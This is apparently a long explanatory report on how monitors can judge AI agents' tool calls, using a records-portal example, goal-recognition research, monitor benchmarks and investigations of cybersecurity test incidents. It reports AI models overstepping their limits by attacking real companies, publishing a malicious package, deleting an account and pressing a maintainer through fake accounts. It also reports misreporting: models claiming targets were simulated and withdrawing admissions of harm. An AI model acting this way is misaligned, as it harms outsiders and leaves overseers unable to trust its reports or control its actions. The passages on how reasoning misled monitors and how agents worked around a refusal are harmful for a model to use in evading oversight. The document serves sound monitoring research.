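The newest cases concern AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a tool that shops on Amazon for its users, and a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. According to Rijo's summary of the ruling in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the user, not Perplexity, accesses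 the site through the agent. The court added that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. That seems too broad, because the ruling concerned a temporary order and one kind of claim, and other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it. The ruling also doesn't make every request lawful. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user's own permission becomes the issue. According to the full headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the user might violate hacking law even if the agent can't.

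The ruling could greatly reduce the legal risk for an agent's supplier. It would have helped Anthropic less in the Georgia case, where the company was both supplier and user. It also gives the agent at the portal no reason to ignore a refusal, because the user, who would then be responsible for the access, had no permission to read the draft either.

### A test for permission

The cases suggest a test that a monitor can apply without first deciding whether an agent is hostile:

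1. Has the owner set a condition for getting this item, such as a login, a payment or approval?
2. If so, would the call meet that condition, or get the item without meeting it?
3. If there is no known condition, does the owner appear to offer the item, or to have exposed it by mistake?

A call that would get an item without meeting a known condition is a violation, even if the server would allow it. If the owner offers the item and has set no condition, the call is permitted. If the owner seems to have made a mistake, the monitor should pause the agent and check.

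The test is stricter than American hacking law. Under it, a refusal aimed at agents counts as a condition even on a page that anyone else can read, where hiQ would probably have had a good defence. This is reasonable because a wrong conviction can put someone in prison, while a wrongly blocked call usually means only that the user goes without one web page.

| Case | Condition the owner had set | Did the request meet it? | Result |
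|---|---|---|---|
| Call 11 | None known, though the portal labels the report a draft | – | Permitted |
| Call 12 | The refusal at call 11 | No | Violation |
| Georgia, if the data cost money | A fee | No | Violation |
| Georgia, if the data was free | A token that the site issued on request | Yes | Permitted |
| AT&T | The request had to come from an iPad | No, the program pretended | Violation |
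| Nova Scotia | None | – | Permitted until private data appears |

Call 11 is the harder of the two portal calls to judge, because the label "draft" suggests that the county may not have published the report. But the county's own search listed the report, and the agent requests it at the documented address, where the county can refuse access. A monitor could reasonably pause the call to ask whether the user wants drafts, but it has no grounds to treat the call as an intrusion.

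After the 403, the agent knows the county won't give it the report under the present conditions. The older address doesn't check logins, so call 12 would get the draft without the agent showing that it's allowed to have it. A 200 response doesn't change that. The Power Ventures case is the closest parallel because the visitor there also changed its route after being refused.

This verdict could change if the county's current documentation said that drafts are open for public comment at the older address, or if an official approved the request by email. The monitor should accept such evidence only from the site's owner. An old forum post is not enough, and neither is a visitor's comment on the portal, which an attacker could have written to mislead the agent. The agent's own view that the refusal must be a technical fault shouldn't count either, because although 403s do sometimes result from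 faults, the county can fix them.

The monitor also needs information about the condition to apply the test. A judge that never receives the results of earlier calls can't apply it to call 12, and a site's own defences may not connect the two requests if they come from different network addresses. If the agent had come across the older address before trying the documented one, it would not have bypassed a refusal. The label would then be the only evidence against the same request for the same draft, and the monitor should check with the county before allowing it.

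## What the sequence of actions reveals

An agent's request for the draft of report 4107 is a violation if the county has just refused the same request, but only doubtful if the agent hasn't asked before. The order of an agent's calls may also reveal its goal. Researchers call this inference goal recognition. It is the reverse of planning, because it works from some of the steps back to the goal they serve.

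Bayes' rule gives the basic calculation. Write R for reconnaissance, C for data collection and O for the calls the monitor has observed:

P(R | O) / P(C | O) = [P(O | R) / P(O | C)] × [P(R) / P(C)]

The last fraction is the odds of reconnaissance before the monitor looks at the run, and the fraction before it is the likelihood ratio. Each call multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor, as in the sequential scan test, but here the factor depends on the earlier calls. A call that is equally likely under both goals has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged even if it looks suspicious.

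The scan test used the same factor for every failure, but at the portal the factor should depend on how much each call helps with each goal.

### Comparing the cost of each goal

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to calculate this. They use a planner, a program that finds the cheapest series of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. For each possible goal G, the planner runs twice. It finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, c(G, O), and of the cheapest plan that doesn't, c(G, not O). The difference determines how well the goal explains the actions:

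Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

The positive number β sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. If the observed actions are a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and G is a poor explanation for them. If every plan for G includes them, an agent pursuing G is certain to take them.

Suppose the portal offered all its published reports as a single download, and each call costs 1. A collector could finish in one call, or in seven if it also made the six guesses in calls 3 to 8, so Δ is 6. If β is 0.5, a collector has about a 5 percent chance of making those guesses. An intruder who wants to know how the portal responds to missing numbers has to guess, so the probability under reconnaissance is 1. The guesses would therefore multiply the odds of reconnaissance by about 21. If β is 1, they would multiply the odds by about 400, so the result depends heavily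 on β, which the monitor's designer would have to estimate.

The portal in the example has no such download, and an honest agent would also have to guess, so the factor is 1. Guessing is evidence against an agent only if an honest agent would have had an easier way to do the job.

The method can also rank the wrong goal highest for a long time. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals by a slightly indirect route. Three wrong goals are the most likely until step 3, and two wrong goals are the most likely after step 7. The right goal stands out only after step 11.

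They also tested the method on simulated attacks on computer servers, with an average of 15 possible goals. When the program received only 10 percent of the attacker's actions, it always ranked the real goal as most likely, but an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. With half of the actions, it always ranked the real goal first without a tie. But every possible goal was some combination of break-in, vandalism and theft. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the program would have matched even an innocent run to the attack that fitted best. The test shows that the method can tell attacks apart, but not that it can tell an attack from data collection.

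The model also assumes that the agent knows its starting situation completely. An honest agent that overlooked the download would look like an intruder, because the planner would treat its guesses as a deliberate detour.

### Attack plans and linked alerts

An alternative is to write down in advance how attacks usually proceed. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, gave their program a small library of hackers' plans. In one plan, a hacker steals information by scanning the system, breaking in, gaining full control, copying the data and deleting the logs. Some steps must come before others, so only certain steps are possible at any moment.

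In this library, a scan alone is consistent with theft, vandalism and simple information gathering, and a hacker may have more than one of these goals. Later steps narrow down the possible goals.

Geib and Goldman designed the program for hackers who hide some of their actions. Given reports of a break-in and deleted logs, it infers that a scan came before the break-in and that someone removed the logs afterward. Allowing for up to three hidden actions, it finds nine possible sequences and rates theft and vandalism as equally likely.

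An action monitor on the agent's side receives every tool call, so it has less need to infer hidden ones. But it can still check how the agent got what it needed to take a step. If the results of calls 1 to 11 don't mention the older address, the agent must have guessed it, remembered it from training or got it from somewhere outside the run. That is a good reason to look more closely, though none of these sources is necessarily hostile.

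Writing out whole plans is laborious and misses attacks that nobody has thought of. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (Cui, 2002) describes a more flexible method, which links alerts by what each step makes possible. Each type of alert has a prerequisite, which must be true for the attack to succeed, and a consequence, which may be true if it does. Suppose one alert reports a scan that could reveal a vulnerable service, and a later one reports an attempt to exploit that service. The program links them because the consequence of the first matches the prerequisite of the second.

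Cui conjectured that linked alerts are more likely to be correct than isolated ones, and considering only linked alerts significantly reduced the false alert rate in the experiments. This makes sense on a network, where many false alarms are unrelated. An agent's calls are different, because even an honest agent uses one result to choose the next call. At the portal, the error at call 9 supplies the field for call 10, and the result of call 10 reveals the draft the agent requests at call 11. The links show that the calls belong to one line of work, but a collector's calls would be linked in the same way.

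Linking calls by prerequisites would also miss the most important connection in the run, which is between the refusal at call 11 and the attempt at call 12 to get the same report through the older address. Call 12 depends on call 10, which revealed that report 4107 exists, but not on call 11, because the agent could have used the older address without being refused first. A monitor therefore needs a separate rule to detect a refusal followed by an attempt to get the same item another way.

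Researchers are now adapting similar methods to agents. *ChainWatch* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls made through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It notes that the published tests of three existing defences did not include attacks spread over several steps. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch's method as a hidden Markov model with six attack stages. Such a model estimates the stage of an attack, which nobody can observe directly, from the sequence of visible calls. For data-gathering agents, it would also need to allow for an innocent run, or it might assign calls 3 to 11 to the early stages of an attack.

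### How long two goals can look the same

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a measure of how long an agent can act before its goal becomes clear. They call a series of steps non-distinctive if it could be the start of an optimal plan for either of two different goals. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such series:

wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive series π

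Keren and colleagues use the example of a simplified airport with one entrance and separate gates for domestic and international flights. A passenger can walk four steps before having to turn towards one gate or the other, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. They show that a single barrier can reduce it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

In the records-portal example, the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is eleven calls. Both a collector and an intruder could sensibly make calls 1 to 11, so there is no evidence about which one the agent is until it decides how to respond to the refusal. Even then, an intruder may stop, as a careful collector would, and all of its reconnaissance will have taken place within those eleven calls.

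A more capable judge wouldn't help if it saw only these calls. The monitor needs evidence from outside the sequence, such as the user's request, or someone has to change the portal. If the county published a complete list of its reports, a collector would no longer need to guess numbers, so guessing at call 3 would already suggest some other goal and the wcd would fall to two calls.

Keren and colleagues instead reduce the wcd by removing actions, on the condition that every goal can still be reached in as few steps as before. Forbidding the agent from guessing report numbers would break that condition, since some reports are not in the index. Shutting down the older address would meet the condition and protect the draft, but the first eleven calls would remain just as ambiguous.

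The measure applies only loosely to the portal. It assumes that agents act optimally, that actions have predictable results and that both the agent and the observer know the full situation. None of these conditions reliably holds when an agent explores an unfamiliar website. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extended the measure to agents that don't always take the best route, which is closer to how AI agents behave.

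### What call 12 proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 runs that reach a refusal like call 11 is reconnaissance, so the prior odds are 1:999. Suppose also that an agent tries the older address with probability 0.6 if its goal is reconnaissance and 0.05 if its goal is collection. Call 12 is then quite strong evidence of reconnaissance, with a likelihood ratio of 12, but it raises the odds to only 12:999, a probability of about 1.2 percent.

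The same calculation is easier to follow with 100,000 runs:

| | Reconnaissance | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the refusal | 100 | 99,900 |
| Runs that then try the older address | 60 | 4,995 |

Of the 5,055 agents that go around the refusal, 4,995 are collectors that overreach. All 5,055 have broken the limits of the task, so call 12 can prove a breach of scope even though hostile intent is still unlikely.

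The figure of 0.05 may be too low, since agents in ScopeBench crossed stated limits much more often than that. Overreach is weaker evidence of intent when ordinary agents do it often. If 30 percent of honest agents tried the older address, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of reconnaissance to 0.2 percent.

A step that helps an intruder but not a collector would be better evidence of hostility. For example, the probability that an agent requests the portal's password file might be 0.3 if it is doing reconnaissance and 0.0001 if it is collecting data legitimately. That single request would raise the odds of reconnaissance from 1:999 to about 3:1.

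Several weaker signs can also add up, but only if they are reasonably independent. Three steps with a likelihood ratio of 12 each would raise the probability of reconnaissance from 0.1 percent to 63 percent. But if the agent tries three old addresses in a row, the second and third attempts add much less evidence than the first, because an overeager collector that has gone around the refusal once is likely to try again.

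The monitor therefore has good grounds to block call 12 and report a violation, but not to accuse the user of planning an attack.

### Whether probing predicts an attack

Security advice often treats scanning as the first stage of an attack. Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005) tested this in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors* by monitoring two target computers on a busy university subnet for 48 days. They sorted the traffic into scans and attacks, then matched scans with attacks that came from the same source address to the same target.

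Port scans preceded only about 5 percent of attacks, and more than half of attacks followed no scan of any kind, according to the university's summary in *Are Port Scans Precursors to Attack?* (Schneier, 2005). These figures are shares of attacks, but someone who has just detected a scan needs to know what share of scans lead to attacks, which could be much higher or lower. For example, if there were 100 attacks and only five port scans, each followed by a different attack, port scans would precede 5 percent of attacks, but 100 percent of port scans would be followed by an attack.

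Press reports sometimes mixed up the two. Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005) stated that few port scans result in an attack, citing the 5 percent figure. InternetNews' *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005) gives more useful numbers. Of the vulnerability scans, which check for a particular weakness, 21 percent led to an attack, as did 71 percent of the combined port and vulnerability scans. One of Schneier's readers quoted the researchers' conclusion that port scans alone "did not appear to be a good indicator of a future attack".

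There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought the analysis too simple, and Schneier agreed. The researchers used the number of packets in a connection to distinguish scans from attacks, but some attacks need only one packet, so Ullrich suspected that they had counted some attacks as scans. Matching by source address also misses anyone who scans from one machine and attacks from another. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, said that choices in the experiment's setup may have affected the results.

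What happens after a scan also depends on what the scan finds. During one later Internet-wide scan, about 2 percent of the scanned machines on a university network replied, and intrusion alerts suggested that an estimated 8 percent of those that replied were eventually compromised. That is at least 142 machines but only about one in 600 of those scanned, so a machine that replied was much more likely to be compromised than the average scanned machine.

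These studies observed attackers on networks, not AI agents, so their percentages don't apply to the portal, but the difference between the two kinds of scan probably does. Calls 3 to 8 show what exists, as a port scan does, and are weak evidence that anything worse will follow. A call that tests the portal for a known flaw would be much more worrying. Knowing how often an attack follows also helps in deciding how urgently to respond.

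### Whole runs and single calls

According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most monitors in commercial use judge each call separately. A monitor that judges whole runs can connect call 12 with call 11, but it won't necessarily make better decisions overall. In ScopeJudge, adding the agent's earlier calls made six of the eight judges worse. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one monitor that judged each action alone and another that also used the history. Both cut a single compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points in a coding task, but neither gave measurable protection when several agents colluded. An attacker could have one agent map the portal and another request the draft, so that neither agent's history looks suspicious.

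*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors can predict a violation from the steps before it. It contains 1,000 short sequences of actions in five areas, including cybersecurity. Half lead to an unethical act, but the monitor receives only the steps before that act, each of which looks acceptable alone. Given all of those steps, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 0.82 and human volunteers reached 0.91. Scores rose as the monitors received more of the steps, so the sequences contained useful evidence.

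A monitor that flagged every sequence would have scored 0.67, because half of the sequences were unethical. GPT-4o scored only 0.61, and three models built specifically to detect unsafe content scored 0.26 or less. The human score is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed volunteers who did very badly.

Asking the open Qwen3 models to reason before answering usually made them worse. The largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.59. The most common mistakes in the Qwen3 family included trusting steps that followed a formal procedure and judging each step in isolation, so a monitor can fail to use the history even when it has all of it.

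The researchers also calculated what share of alarms would be correct if 8 percent of sequences were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 percent of the unethical sequences. Gemma3-27B missed only 14 percent, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

PreAct-Bench may also be easier than the portal in one respect, because a language model wrote its unethical sequences around a hidden aim. The steps in those sequences fitted that aim about twice as well as the steps in the ethical sequences did. In the portal case, calls 1 to 11 could be exactly the same under both goals.

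Judging a monitor on whole runs can also hide badly timed alarms. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 9,429 model-generated runs of coding agents, with the first violating step marked in each bad run. It measured how often the first alarm in a detected bad run came at that step or within the next three. A monitor with 847 fixed rules detected 86 percent of the bad runs, but its first alarm fell within that window in only 23 percent of the runs it detected, about the same as with random timing. It therefore gave a well-timed alarm in about 20 percent of all bad runs.

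Over three-quarters of the monitor's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. In the portal example, a monitor that raised an alarm at call 4, which is harmless, would get credit for detecting the run in which the agent goes around the refusal. It would raise the same alarm even if the agent later stopped at the refusal. A test of whole-run monitors should therefore report when they raise alarms as well as how many bad runs they detect.

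Using the full history also takes more computing. If a run has 49 calls of equal length and the judge rereads everything after each one, it reads 1,225 calls' worth of text instead of 49, or 25 times as much. *AgentTrust* reduces this by saving earlier judgements and, when possible, examining only what has changed. At the portal, this would work only if the saved material still included the refusal.

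### The cost of waiting

A monitor usually gets more evidence by watching more steps, but it has to let the agent take them. Whether it should wait depends on how much harm those steps could do.

At the portal, waiting carries little expected loss until the refusal. Using the values given earlier, wrongly blocking a call is a loss of 1, and allowing a hostile call for published reports is a loss of 2. If one run in 1,000 is hostile, and each of the nine calls from 3 to 11 in such a run carries a loss of 2, allowing all nine has an expected loss of 0.018. Blocking even one of them on suspicion has an expected loss of nearly 1.

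The calculation changes at call 12 because the next step would release the draft. Allowing it might help reveal whether the agent is hostile, but would probably permit a violation with a loss of 50.

Blocking the call protects the county's draft and can still provide some of the evidence that waiting would have. A well-behaved collector will report that it couldn't get the draft and finish the rest of the job. If the agent instead looks for a third route, that shows the first detour was deliberate.

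## How far to trust stated reasons

Before call 12 of the records-portal example, the agent might write that the refusal looks like a technical fault and that the older address is probably an official copy. The user might add that they work for the county and may read drafts. These claims could be true, but the agent may have reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, and the user may be lying.

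### Four exercises that reached real systems

The best-documented cases of misleading explanations by agents are the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data, called the flag. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

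Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model described the site as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package with a particular name. No such package existed, and the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model wrote early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because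 the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

The exercise shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica, and scanned about 9,000 targets. It broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

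An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. In the same run it broke into a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed the systems were part of it, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. So the investigators had at first accepted much the same explanation that a monitor would have found in the transcripts.

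### Testing an explanation by changing the evidence

Anthropic revised its view partly because of resampling experiments. The researchers cut off the record of a run at an important point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. A second model graded whether the harmful action still happened. If an agent attacks a system only because it thinks the system is simulated, evidence that the system is real should make it attack less often.

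For Opus 4.7, the researchers resampled from around the point where it found the real company:

| What the researchers added | Continuations that touched the real site | Continuations that changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
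| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

These results fit the reasons Opus 4.7 gave. It already described the company as real, so more evidence of that made little difference, but signs that it lacked permission did make a difference. Still, its belief that it had permission was very weak. It answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no such permission.

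Mythos 5's explanation fits its behaviour much less well. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, it acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11 percent of continuations without signs that it was, and in about 88 percent with them. With or without those signs, it went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of continuations. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of continuations.

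The model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool call results one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only 1 percent.

Questioning Mythos 5 did not reliably produce a better account. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when asked to justify continuing. It admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

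The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, was less reassuring than it first appeared. When the researchers resampled from the point where the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, and it never did so when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. In another experiment, when they told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Its theory about a simulated internet may therefore have mattered less than the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

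Reminders about scope also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message. This is one reason to use monitors that explain each block, because the explanation reaches the agent just as it chooses what to do next.

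The percentages are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often agents misbehave. Many of the continuations start from runs that had already gone wrong, and in the longer continuations another model simulated the servers' replies. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for doubts missing from their written reasoning, but found only weak signs of them.

### Similar findings from the British tests

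The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, though its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

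Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

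Anthropic's recreations suggest that newer models are better but still far from reliable. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the model described at least part of the situation as fake. This is hard to interpret because the situations really were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when it was false.

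Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, but its staff have published related work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an August document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and had access only to that document.

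### How the monitors performed

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The percentages are shares of the agent's actions or turns, so even a fairly low percentage can be enough to interrupt a run.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber misuse classifiers | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
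| Auto mode's judge | 66% blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Offline monitor with the agent's reasoning | About 1% flagged | Caught, rate not published | About 50% flagged |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Probably missed | Not published |

The live blocking monitor did best, but Anthropic had built it after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour.

The misuse classifiers would have ended all three runs almost at once, probably because the prompts described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. They would have protected the companies by stopping the whole exercise, including the part Anthropic had authorised. This is why Anthropic doesn't use them, or auto mode, in its cybersecurity tests.

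Auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. Its judge doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation could not influence it. When the researchers resampled from the points where the judge had blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried to get around the block, but only with simple changes, and the judge blocked it again. The judge did badly on the research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions exempt from blocking. That model rarely resumed its attack after a block, but the judge blocked it too rarely for Anthropic to count on blocks to prevent harm.

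The offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, used Claude Opus 4.8 as its first judge. This judge missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity was permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

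In the research model's case, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor caught that incident only because the agent noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The calls and results alone may not have shown that any outsider was harmed.

The comparison covers only three incidents and gives no false positive rates for harmless runs. It is good evidence that an agent's reasoning can badly mislead a monitor, but it can't show how often this happens.

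### Whether a monitor should read the reasoning

Reasoning can reveal a plan long before the agent carries it out. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package, but it didn't succeed until about 1,400 actions in. A monitor that took the plan seriously would have had many hours to intervene. Reasoning can also reveal what an agent knows. At the portal, a sentence such as "the older address doesn't check logins" would show that the agent was deliberately getting around the refusal, whereas the call shows only a different address.

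Anthropic asks outside evaluators to monitor a model's thinking as well as its actions and network activity, so it evidently considers the thinking useful. It also asks them to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise, which might help the monitor resist a persuasive argument.

But models don't always write down everything that influences them, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of a harmless action. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make this worse by teaching it to hide its real reasons. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

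Training may also teach a model particular excuses. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models may have become biased towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. A monitor built on a similar model could share that bias, though Anthropic didn't test this.

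Reading the reasoning also seems to help only a little on average. In ScopeJudge, the two recommended judges did hardly any better with the full trajectory, which included the reasoning. But it may still help a lot in some cases and hurt a lot in others, as the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents suggest.

A sensible compromise is to use an agent's reasoning only as evidence against a call. One judge would assess the calls without seeing the reasoning. Another would read the reasoning only for admissions, such as a plan to get around a refusal or a remark that the target is real. The monitor would flag a call if either judge did. This should have raised at least one flag in each of Anthropic's three incidents, because the version that didn't see the reasoning caught Mythos 5 and the version that did caught the other two.

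The price is more false alarms. If the judges' false positive rates are f₁ and f₂, the combined rate f satisfies:

max(f₁, f₂) ≤ f ≤ f₁ + f₂

Two judges that each wrongly flag 0.4 percent of harmless calls could together wrongly flag up to 0.8 percent. The extra false alarms might fall mostly on careful agents, because an agent that considers whether a request is allowed produces more suspicious sentences than one that doesn't. The second judge would have to distinguish a doubt that leads the agent to stop or ask from one the agent dismisses before carrying on.

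### When the user claims to be authorised

Attackers can lie about authorisation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to help break into organisations' systems, telling it that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless on their own.

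Anyone can make a general claim to be a security tester, so it is weak evidence. If, to use invented numbers, 90 percent of genuine testers mention their authorisation and 80 percent of attackers pretend to have some, the claim multiplies the odds that the user is genuine by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Refusing everyone who makes the claim would be no better, since it would mostly affect honest testers.

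A user can also be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was when it told Claude that there was no internet access. Vetting the user carefully would not have corrected that mistake.

### Verified access

AI companies can check some customers before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to iTnews, the model lacks the safety classifiers built into the generally available Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes some restrictions on security work for vetted users and organisations.

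Vetting makes a claim of authorisation more credible, because an attacker has to do more than make the claim and the company knows whom to hold responsible. A monitor could reasonably start by treating a vetted user as less likely to be hostile.

But verifying a user doesn't show that the target has agreed. A genuine security company can test the wrong server, and one of its employees can misuse the account. The agent may also go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic and the British institute were entitled to use Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, and in both cases the model acted against outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

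The wrong people can also get access. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly got into the restricted Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The original report's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Even so, a monitor that relaxed its rules for every account in the programme would have relaxed them for this group too.

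Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal off their test environments and monitor runs as they happen. It is preparing similar practices for Mythos 5's approved users. These measures fill a gap in customer verification because they restrict each run instead of relying on the customer's reputation.

### Claims that someone can check

Many explanations contain a factual claim that someone other than the speaker can check.

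| Claim | Independent check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "This internet is simulated" | The operator tests from outside the run whether traffic can reach the public internet | Whether a later change will open a connection |
| "This machine is part of the exercise" | Software compares its address with a list fixed before the run | Whether the list is correct |
| "I own this website" | The user publishes a random code on the site | Whether the user gained control of the site by breaking in |
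| "The owner hired me to test it" | Someone contacts the owner using details that didn't come from the user, and confirms the systems and dates | Whether the agent will keep to them |
| "The refusal is a fault" | The owner confirms it, or current official documentation gives another route | Whether the confirmation covers this particular item |
| "I will only read data" | The operator gives the agent read-only credentials | Whether the agent may read that data |
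| "I need the data for research" | No direct check, though a judge can compare the requests with the stated topic | What the user will do with the data |

The agent shouldn't do these checks alone. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet connection was real. It found a genuine security certificate that matched the published original, but still decided it was in a replica. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. An operator could have settled the question by testing the connection before the run, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

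If nobody can check a claim in time, the monitor can ignore it when judging the call. This will sometimes delay honest work, so for low-risk calls it may not be worth asking for a reason. At the portal, calls 3 to 8 are permitted whether or not the user is a researcher.

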